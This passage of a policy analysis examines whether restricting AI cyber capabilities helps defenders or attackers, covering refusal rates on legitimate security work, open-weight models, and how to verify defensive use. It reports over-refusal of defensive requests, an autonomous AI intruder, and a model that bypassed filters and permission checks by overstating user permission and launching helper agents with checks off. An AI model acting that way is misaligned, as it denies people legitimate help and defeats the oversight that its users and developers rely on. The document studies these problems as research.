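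Developers who publish their models' weights cannot rely on such restrictions. An agreement could require them to try, before publication, to restore any attack skill they claim to have removed, and to report how much computing power and data this took. If a few days of training restores the skill, the parties should treat the model as if it still had the skill.

Developers whose models write patches could share responsibility for the time between a patch's publication and its installation. They could send each fix privately and ask the maintainers to publish the changed code on the day users can install it, instead of weeks earlier. Mozilla has already moved its small Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Volunteer projects that review every change in public would find it harder to hold back the code, and model developers cannot make the owner of an old industrial controller install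 the update.

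## Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

A restriction that keeps an AI model away from some attackers can still make everyone less safe if it hinders the people who fix flaws even more. Opponents of restriction think this is the usual result, because criminals can switch to a model without safeguards while hospitals and banks follow the rules. Supporters reply that restrictions stop attackers who have little skill and delay the others while defenders install patches.

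### A race to the same flaw

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose defenders and attackers are both searching the document reader's code, and neither has noticed the missing length check. Defenders find such a flaw at an average rate d and attackers at an average rate a, and both rates stay constant. The probability that defenders find it first is their share of the combined rate:

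d / (d + a)

If defenders and attackers start with equal rates, the defenders' share of the combined rate is 50 per cent. A restriction that leaves defenders with 75 per cent of their rate and attackers with 50 per cent raises that share to 0.75 / 1.25, or 60 per cent. One that leaves defenders with 60 per cent and attackers with 90 per cent lowers it to 0.60 / 1.50, or 40 per cent. Whether the share rises or falls depends on whose rate is reduced by the larger proportion.

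The calculation omits a lot, above all slow patching. Finding the flaw first is little use if an attacker finds it before users install the fix. Suppose each side would need 100 days on average to find the flaw, and defenders then need 30 more days to write and distribute the patch. The probability that defenders find the flaw first and attackers miss it during those 30 days is d / (d + a) × e^(−30a), or about 37 per cent. If a restriction halves both search rates, this rises to 43 per cent, because attackers are less likely to find the flaw before the patch is out. Slowing both sides' searches equally can therefore help defenders, but if the restriction also stretches the 30 days to 60, the probability falls back to 37 per cent.

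Attackers also differ in how easily they can get around a restriction. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups of attackers and defenders would need to replace an AI model that its developer withholds, for instance by stealing it, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a foreign release. The baseline assumes an average of about 1.05 years for well-resourced attackers and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. After one year, a well-resourced attacker would have a 61 per cent chance of holding a substitute, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary defender, so withholding the model would favour the attacker. Publishing it would help defenders more than well-resourced attackers, but it would help opportunistic attackers most, because they have hardly any other way to get a substitute.

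Commey used assumed figures to compare four policies, from controlled access to publication with few safeguards. Each policy came out best for some choice of numbers, and he does not conclude that developers should publish. Choosing between them requires evidence on how much restrictions slow defenders and how easily attackers find a replacement.

### The investigators whom the safeguards blocked

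The best-documented harm to defenders comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran commands on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder, an autonomous AI system, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm.

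The investigators needed to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events, and they first gave the log to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left their company.

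Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because it works with open-weight models for a living, and that most organisations couldn't. He adds that the switch delayed the response, although Hugging Face gives no figure for the time lost. Hugging Face itself advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

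The case is much weaker evidence about attackers. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which AI model the intruder was using. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that the intrusion had come from a test of its own models. According to Bianco, OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for the test. An ordinary criminal cannot arrange for a developer to do this, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

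Vetted access might have prevented the problem. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers investigating break-ins, but approval can take two days, so an organisation has to apply before it needs help. An agreement would also have to leave investigators an alternative when a filter wrongly blocks them. If an agreement had prevented Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would not have had the model it fell back on.

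### How often models refuse defensive work

Security researchers had been complaining about Anthropic's safeguards since the release of Fable 5 in June. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team, who said the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post.

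Anthropic had expected complaints about its filters. It sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That average includes people who do no security work, so the rate for security staff was presumably much higher.

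The filter that Anthropic added to get the June access order lifted made matters worse for defenders. Anthropic admits that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company had found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit that had worried the government. Blocking that exploit in Fable 5 therefore did little to hinder attackers.

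Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users still get some help, but Opus 4.8 is much worse at finding flaws than Fable 5's underlying model. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that this hurts the organisations that most need help, since most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris, who wrote it, would keep some guardrails and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders.

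The most careful measurement of refusals concerns older models. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them overall:

| Model or task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
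| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| Securing a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other requests. Saying that the work was authorised made a refusal more likely. The models refused half of the requests that contained both such words and a claim of authorisation. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers make them too.

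These rates need caution because Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic answers as refusals, and developers have since replaced both the models and the filters. Students' log files also caused the models no problems, whereas Hugging Face's log did, probably because it contained so many live attack commands. Above all, the study covers only defenders. A model that refuses 12 per cent of defenders' requests would improve their odds against attackers if it refused 90 per cent of theirs, but would leave the odds unchanged if it refused 12 per cent of attackers' requests too.

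Bianco calls the time defenders lose to such refusals the "safety penalty." He wants security teams to record how often their models refuse, which would give better figures than anyone has now. He also claims that adversaries don't incur this penalty, but whether that is true depends on what tools they use.

### What attackers use

Attackers use both commercial and open-weight models, in proportions that are hard to establish. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open models. The groups used the models for mundane tasks and to develop advanced malware. They might have expanded anyway, so the increase doesn't measure what the models contributed, but it suggests that experienced hackers benefit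 from models much less capable than the best ones.

Criminals have noticed the open models too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. The safety organisation SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

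Yet attackers have also used commercial models that their developers monitor, including the suspected Chinese state hackers who used Claude Code in 2025. The legal and security site Lawfare describes a less skilled attacker who relied on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He often typed only vague instructions, and Claude looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code and harvested the data. He mainly had to frame his requests so that the model would accept them.

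This case supports both sides. The attacker lacked the skill to do the work himself, so a better filter might have stopped him, as supporters of restriction would expect. But the safeguards at the time failed. Lawfare adds that he could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine.

Developers' threat reports can't show which kind of model attackers prefer, because each developer sees only what happens on its own service. Someone running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware wouldn't appear in any of them. Saxe reads the reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as showing that, up to July 2026, AI had mostly improved existing methods, especially reconnaissance and deceiving people. If that is right, the more advanced skills that developers restrict had not yet mattered much to attackers, and losing access to them would have hindered attackers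 little.

Bianco says that state-sponsored groups switched to models they run on their own machines after commercial developers banned them. A ban that forces attackers to switch still hinders them, because they have to set up hardware and accept a weaker model. How much it hinders them depends on how much weaker that model is.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models on cyber by finding the earlier closed model it matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

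Two other tests compare open-weight and closed models directly. TechInformed reports how Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's code engine. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks in November.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Difference |
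|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| ExploitBench, running any command (TechInformed) | Kimi K3 | Most capable models compared | 0 of 41 tasks against an average of 20 |
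| Vals, simulated networks (Mediafax) | DeepSeek | GPT-6 Sol with restricted access | 73% of goals against 81% |

Open-weight models lag by about half a year overall, but the lag varies widely by task. They are close behind at breaking into ordinary networks and far behind at writing difficult exploits. Similarly, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at reproducing known flaws but trailed both at developing exploits. Even the Vals gap widened in the harder of its two scenarios, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's. GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of the 31 goals in that scenario, and DeepSeek achieved 21.

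Open-weight models are also cheap. An attempt in the Vals test cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. An attacker who can make ten attempts for the price of one may accept a weaker model. Vals's chief executive pointed out that defenders benefit from the same low prices.

The lag between open-weight and closed models could grow or shrink. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind, one of them should have matched Mythos Preview by October or November 2026. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the sudden advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Closed models have also kept improving. The two newer Astra models broke into a simulated network called Zero Energy, while AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

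Open-weight models limit how much a restriction can slow either side. If attackers and defenders who lose access to a closed model both switch to the same open one, their odds in the race return to 50 per cent. Vetted defenders who keep the closed model do better than that. Unvetted defenders fall behind only if they switch more slowly than attackers. Bianco thinks they will, because few organisations can run a large model themselves. Some will also be reluctant to let a Chinese model work on their internal systems, which is one of Saxe's reasons for wanting American companies to publish stronger open models.

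### Whether the restrictions have bought time

The best evidence for the supporters comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early access to Mythos Preview. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the flaws disclosed by 13 American participants and 267 Chinese firms in the six months before and after the launch. Anthropic does not allow the Chinese firms to use its models.

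The participants' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to those of the Chinese firms, or by 36 flaws per firm each month. The rise was largest for serious flaws. The participants' own teams found about 32 flaws a month per firm, up from four. The extra work did not seem to slow repairs. The participants fixed flaws reported by one large outside programme at least as fast as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent.

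Chinese firms are smaller and disclose flaws under different rules, so Mosk also compared the participants with 26 large firms outside China. In that comparison, the increase was only about 40 per cent, and less certain. Early access evidently raised these defenders' search rate, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which firms they are compared with.

Attackers did not exploit more flaws after the launch, even though they had many more disclosures to study. Both before and after it, they exploited about 6.5 of the participants' flaws a month within three months of disclosure. These counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The number of zero-days that attackers used did not fall either, so there is no sign yet that the participants prevented attacks by finding flaws early.

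Attacks probably stayed level because something other than a shortage of exploits limited attackers, such as the number of people they had to run operations. In Mosk's figures, published exploit code for the participants' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in step with disclosures in the comparison with the 26 firms, but attackers did not use more of these exploits. This is evidence against the explanation a supporter might give, that attackers lacked Mythos Preview's skill at turning patches into exploits, although the figures don't test that explanation directly.

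Mosk compared defenders who had the model with defenders who didn't, and attackers never had official access. His study therefore shows what selected defenders gained from early access, but not what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. Some of the benefit reached other firms. Outside researchers who had worked only on the participants' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors.

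Time helps defenders only if they can use it. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so many of the flaws may still have been unfixed. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the patches.

For Commey, a head start is useful only if a defender finishes deploying protection before attackers get a substitute and before the model becomes public. Suppose attackers need six months on average to get a substitute, and the developer publishes the model after six months. Under Commey's assumptions about waiting times, a defender who needs three months on average has about a 63 per cent chance of finishing in time, while a defender who needs a year on average has about a 26 per cent chance. Apple and a small water company could easily differ that much in how long they need.

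There is less evidence that restrictions have held back unskilled attackers. The newer filters perform well in tests, and the difficulty of getting exploits out of Fable 5.1 suggests that the attacker in the Lawfare case would have a harder time with it today. But he could use GLM-5.2 or Qwen instead, which would probably be enough for a badly secured network. He has no such alternative yet for difficult exploits. After the Hugging Face incident, Epoch AI judged that the strongest cyber abilities were still available only through the two companies' access programmes, because open-weight models lacked them.

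### Restricting only what attackers cannot get elsewhere

The gap between tasks suggests that an agreement should restrict only the work that open-weight models do badly. A filter that stops Fable 5 from helping to build a chain of browser exploits denies attackers help they would struggle to replace. Attackers lose nothing when a filter stops it from reading an attack log, because they can use GLM-5.2 instead.

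Anthropic proposes to rate each method of bypassing its safeguards partly by how far the resulting capability exceeds that of other available tools. An agreement could require developers to rate their restrictions in the same way, and to drop a restriction once freely available models had made it pointless.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) object to filters that ban whole topics. They propose weighing an answer's benefit to defenders, including how often legitimate users ask for it, against how much it would contribute to an attack. Under this scheme, a request for help securing a system would normally be answered, whereas the 2024 models refused over 40 per cent of such requests.

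Any list of restricted tasks would go out of date quickly. Wassenaar's members took four years to agree on an exemption, and in that time new open-weight models would make the list obsolete several times. The parties could agree on the principle and let a technical body such as AISI revise the list every few months.

Governments could also try to slow the release of open-weight models. According to Lawfare, the American and Chinese governments will probably each restrict the publication of highly capable weights, for their own reasons. If both did, attackers would wait longer for an open substitute, and restrictions on closed models would become more effective. Defenders blocked by mistake by those restrictions would also wait longer unless the governments arranged emergency access, which an investigator needs within the hour when an intruder is in the network.

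## Can outsiders tell permitted work from forbidden work?

Even a well-chosen restriction achieves little if nobody can tell whether people obey it. A government that promises to use AI only for defence may be lying, so its rivals will want a way to check. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that rivals can agree to arm only for defence if each can see that the other's arms are defensive. If they can't see this, two governments that have no wish to attack each other may still prepare to do so.

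### Jervis's four cases

Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours arm out of fear, and everyone ends up less safe. He thought the dilemma's severity depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell forces built for attack from forces built for defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
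|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may want to strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can often be secure at once |
| Observers can tell them apart | Peaceful states can arm without alarming anyone and get warning of an attack, but aggression may still succeed | Doubly stable |

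Jervis thought Europe before the First World War resembled the top left case and most of history was closest to the top right. In the bottom row, peaceful states can recognise one another and agree to ban the weapons that only an attacker needs.

Jervis's test for a purely defensive weapon was whether it could keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Fortresses pass, as do many products of defensive cyber work, such as rules for detecting intruders or barriers between parts of a network. An exploit fails, and an AI model that can produce all of these fits neither category. Jervis also observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A zero-day that a government keeps secret fits that description, but secrecy alone proves little because defenders also hide how they detect intruders.

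AI models that find and exploit flaws therefore belong in the top row. The column probably varies with the software. Mozilla can repair Firefox and send the update to users within weeks, so more searching for flaws should favour the defence over time. The owner of an old industrial controller may never install a patch, which gives the attacker the advantage. An agreement can't do much about which side has the advantage, but it might move rivals towards the bottom row if it made defenders act in ways that attackers could not easily copy.

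Diplomats had the same argument at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that practical people could still recognise clear cases on either side, even without a fine line between them. Simon's answer works for ransom negotiations and broken logs, but it does not help with an exploit that a maintainer and a spy both want.

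Visible defences don't prove peaceful intentions. Hitler's Germany built fortifications in the west, which made it harder for France to interfere with German plans elsewhere. A state that suddenly patches its whole power grid may be careful, or it may expect retaliation for an attack it is about to launch.

### Breaking in to defend

Jervis's test assumes that defenders stay on their own territory. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan showed that defenders of computer networks often operate outside their own networks.

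A state can build a missile on its own territory, but Buchanan argues that a cyber operation against a particular target usually requires access to the target's network long beforehand, to learn what is there and adapt the code. Governments therefore break in early, even if they only want an option for a future crisis. They also break in for defensive reasons, to learn what a potential attacker is planning. Either way, the intruder gains access that it could use to do damage. He points out that the attackers who wiped computers at Saudi Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would require.

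Buchanan's best example comes from documents Edward Snowden leaked. Defenders at the US National Security Agency wanted to know more about a group of Chinese hackers, so they asked the agency's hackers for help. Buchanan says the American hackers got into five computers that the group used to launch its operations. They found source code, new tools and information about future targets, including biographies of White House officials and employees of defence contractors. The agency could feed this kind of information into automated systems that block attacks on American networks.

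The Americans had a good defensive reason to be there. A Chinese official who discovered the intrusion would have found American spies on five machines, with no way to tell whether they were studying the hackers or preparing to disable the machines. He would have had to judge by how much he trusted Washington and how important the machines were. Buchanan expects such judgements to be wrong sometimes and to cause conflicts that neither side wants.

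Defensive intrusions may not be limited to a few very capable states. Buchanan argues that the United States may need them less than others do, because it already collects so much traffic from the main routes of the internet. States without that advantage have more reason to break in, and AI agents could give them the means by making it easy to enter many networks and look around.

This complicates separating defence from offence by who owns the machine. A rule that confined AI agents to their owners' networks would be easy to understand, but it would forbid some defensive work. An exception for defensive intrusions would be worse, since every government would claim it and the target couldn't check whether an intrusion was defensive.

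### What an observer could inspect

The AI developer, the user's own government and a rival state see very different evidence of the user's work. The table compares their likely access to five kinds of evidence when the user works on the developer's service.

| Evidence | AI developer | User's own government | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Full access | Access by law or agreement | Published weights, or tests as an ordinary customer |
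| Requests and logs | Everything on its own service | What it can legally demand | Nothing, unless it steals them |
| Permission for a test | What the customer supplies | Can ask the system's owner | Knows only about its own systems |
| Network traffic | Connections the model makes through the service | Some traffic on domestic networks | Traffic on its own networks |
| What happened to the flaws | Can compare its model's findings with public reports | Public reports and its agencies' records | Public reports only |

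**The model** shows what a user could do with it, but hardly anything about what the user intends. Anthropic says its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. An inspector who examined those weights would learn how well the model writes exploits, but not whether it was serving the public behind a filter or a penetration tester without one.

Logs are more revealing, especially over a whole session. A defender or an attacker could ask for an exploit that uses the missing length check. If the same user then asks how to hide the exploit in an invoice addressed to a hospital, and has no contract with the hospital, his purpose is fairly clear. But a careful attacker would ask a different model about the invoice. He could also run an open-weight model on his own machine, where no developer keeps a log.

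The owner's written permission is usually the best evidence that a test is allowed. It names the systems, dates and methods. It also exists before the test starts, and the owner can confirm it. Vetted access establishes who the tester is, but each target needs its own permission. A developer could ask the owner to place a code on the machines, much as companies that issue website certificates check who controls a site. This would prove control but not ownership, so an intruder who had already taken over a machine could pass the check.

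Permission also means something different when the user is a government. An intelligence officer who breaks into a foreign ministry's network may be fully authorised under his own country's law without having the ministry's permission. A log that accurately recorded the operation as authorised would be of no use to the ministry.

Network traffic shows which machines communicated and sometimes which tools they used. A realistic penetration test is designed to look like an intrusion, so outsiders can't tell from the traffic whether the network's owner ordered it. A state that finds an AI agent inside its own power grid knows it gave no permission, but it can't tell whether the agent is spying or preparing for sabotage. If the agent came through hijacked machines in a third country, the state may not know who sent it either.

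Outsiders can learn a lot about a finder's purpose from what happens to a flaw after its discovery, but only in retrospect. If the maintainers receive a report and publish a patch, the search helped defenders. But outsiders cannot count the flaws that finders kept. Benincasa notes that a single researcher may report some flaws, sell others and hold back the rest, and that governments can keep flaws without having to account for it publicly. A finder who reports many flaws may therefore still be keeping better ones secret.

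AI might make it easier to infer that an agency is withholding a flaw. Suppose a model finds the missing length check in nine searches out of ten, and an agency has run that model on the document reader for months without reporting anything. An auditor who repeated the search would have good reason to ask why. But the auditor would first need to know which software the agency had searched, which is usually secret too.

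On a commercial service, the developer is in a much better position than the user's government or a rival government to judge the purpose of work while it is under way. The user's government can compel people to answer questions, which a company can't, but it has little reason to expose its own agencies. A rival government has to rely on public records and what it notices on its own networks.

### How developers sort requests

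Developers see the most of how AI models are used, so their methods give some idea of how well anyone can tell permitted work from forbidden work. Anthropic divides cyber requests to its public model Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software, moving stolen data | Block |
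| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving between machines, finding flaws that other public models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Repairing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart | Allow, apart from mistakes |

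The first category includes tasks that Anthropic accepts defenders regularly perform when testing networks, such as evading security software and moving data out. Anthropic prohibits these tasks because they help attackers far more than defenders and appear often in real attacks. In the second category, Anthropic writes, legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Requests contain neither fact, so the filter blocks everyone, and Anthropic relies on its vetted tiers to exempt some people.

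Part of the boundary also changes over time, because whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk depends on whether other widely available models could find it. Anthropic gives a similar example for rating tricks that bypass its safeguards. If someone had tricked a model into discovering the Log4j flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, the trick would have been serious. Today the same trick would rate zero, even with an identical request and answer, because every scanner detects that flaw. A treaty inspector judging an old log would therefore have to reconstruct what other widely available models could do on the day it was recorded.

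Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, filters requests in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to cyber work. A second model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the two results together determine whether to block them. Anthropic trained the second model mainly on long tasks carried out by agents, because those enable the most widespread abuse. The training examples included attacks devised by Anthropic's automated testers.

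The published error rates are less informative than they look. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, under 5 per cent of sessions, includes both correct and mistaken interventions by the safeguards. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this makes it a ceiling on total disruption, not a rate of false alarms. The figure also does not measure how many harmful requests got through. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a method that removed the safeguards wholesale, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

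Blocking more forbidden work can also mean blocking more permitted work. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Opus 5. The categories are also harder to apply than to write down. Log analysis and incident response are on the benign list, yet Anthropic's safeguards blocked investigators at Hugging Face who were doing both.

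Models handle claims about purpose especially badly. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the 2024 models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of those that didn't. Requests that mention authorisation may be more sensitive to begin with, so the researchers removed the claims from those requests and tried again. Refusals fell to 13.7 per cent, which suggests that the claims caused most of the difference.

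Campbell and colleagues also trained a program to predict which requests the models would refuse. Shown one refused request and one answered request, it would pick the refused one about 83 per cent of the time if it used their overall meaning. If it used only the presence of attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation, it would be right 57 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful material. A defender's question about how a piece of malware survives a restart is very close in meaning to a malware writer's question.

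Outsiders can't rely on a user's claim that work is defensive or authorised. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers posed as defensive testers. Among its newer models, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

The model can also distort the evidence. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught cases of the model working around a filter or a faulty permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These cases, together with others in which it started helper agents with the permission checks off, made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. But an inspector who relied on an agent's account of its permissions could be misled even if the user was honest.

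### Why a rival cannot simply inspect

Arms-control inspectors have dealt with dual-use technology before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they visit factories that make chemicals with both civilian and military uses. A company can show an inspector its tanks without making the factory much easier to attack.

*Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, explains why governments resist similar inspections of their cyber forces. Inspectors would have to establish what a state already has and then check that it keeps its promises. Both tasks could expose the state's capabilities and the gaps in its defences.

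Suppose China wanted to prove that an AI agent had searched its electricity network only to repair it. The agent's logs would be the most convincing evidence. These would include a map of the network, a list of flaws, perhaps some working passwords and an exploit for each serious weakness. An American inspector who read them would know how to black out a Chinese city. China could withhold the logs until it had patched everything, but some equipment takes years to replace, and old logs would still show how the network is arranged and which mistakes its engineers tend to make.

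Showing an inspector offensive tools has a different drawback. An exploit may stop working as soon as a rival learns which flaw it uses, because the rival can patch its own machines, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. ExTRUST, the system for comparing stockpiles secretly, avoids revealing the flaws, but it can't show that a state's list is complete.

Governments could instead investigate attacks after they happen, which requires no access to anyone's stockpile. The Stimson Center describes proposals for a consortium of non-governmental experts who would identify the source of an attack using open, standard methods. The proposals have attracted little political support. This approach would also work better for a blackout than for a quiet intrusion, because a blackout shows that someone meant, or at least risked, serious harm. If the victim finds an intruding agent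 before it has done anything, the experts may be able to say who sent it but not why.

### Sharing reports, hiring auditors and changing the definition

Developers could tell one another about misuse. This would help them detect an attacker who asks one company's model for half of an exploit and another's for the rest, since neither company sees the whole request. The American suggestion that laboratories police themselves included sharing such information.

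False alarms would be the main problem with sharing alerts between companies. Suppose a developer handles a million sessions, 100 of them criminal. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the criminal sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 90 criminal sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flagged session in a hundred would be criminal. If companies exchanged every alert, they would mostly circulate the names of penetration testers and students. They would have to investigate alerts first and share only confirmed cases, with details such as the servers and payment accounts an attacker used.

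Sharing seems manageable on those terms between American companies but is much harder between American and Chinese ones. A confirmed case might involve an intelligence agency in either country, and a company that reported its own government's hackers to a foreign competitor could face serious trouble at home. Developers of open-weight models would have little to contribute.

A third-party auditor could examine logs and permissions in confidence and publish only the conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, as The Hacker News reports, so a company can open its systems to a government body, though testing a filter is less intrusive than reading customers' logs. An auditor could not read everything, but a random sample would expose a user who broke the rules often. If the auditor reads a share s of all sessions, the chance of seeing at least one of n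 forbidden sessions is about:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If an auditor reads 1 per cent of sessions, a user with 100 forbidden sessions has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one of them read, compared with 1 per cent for a user with a single forbidden session. The auditor also has to recognise the session as forbidden, which depends on knowing whether the user had permission. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting large campaigns than at detecting an intelligence service that needs one good zero-day.

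Auditing a state is even harder, because a state can run models on its own computers and show the auditor only the ones it chooses. The two governments would also have to agree on an auditor. Britain's institute has the skill, but Beijing is unlikely to see a close American ally as neutral.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise American policy for judging a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, and propose changing what the rules measure. They consider an AI system weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm or gain a military advantage, if it is immediately capable of either, or if it makes such harm much easier to cause. Harm includes physical damage, digital damage and some kinds of propaganda.

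A system can meet this definition through either intention or capability. The intention test would separate a criminal from a researcher, but Gupta and Reddie accept that intention is hard to prove and that waiting for proof prevents little. They therefore add a capability test, under which a system that can generate zero-day exploits is weaponised whatever its developer intended. By that test, Mythos Preview was a weapon even while Mozilla was using it to repair Firefox. The definition identifies dangerous systems more sensibly than a count of computing operations does, but it doesn't distinguish defensive from offensive use.

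One large advantage of measuring capability is that outsiders can do it. Gupta and Reddie want tests that record how quickly a system finds flaws in sample programs and how often its exploits work. A US standards body would design the tests, and companies would submit their models to a secure government facility cut off from outside networks. Gupta and Reddie would also count abilities that someone could add with cheap modifications, so the tests would cover an open-weight model whose attack skills could be restored with a little retraining. They concede that developers could train models to do well on the tests, and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

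An agreement could use one half of the definition, measured capability, to decide which systems need logs, audits and vetted users, and the other half, deliberate use and its effects, to decide whether anyone had broken the rules. A rival could observe some of those effects without inspections. But an unused zero-day has had no effect yet, so a government could hold thousands of them and still claim to comply.
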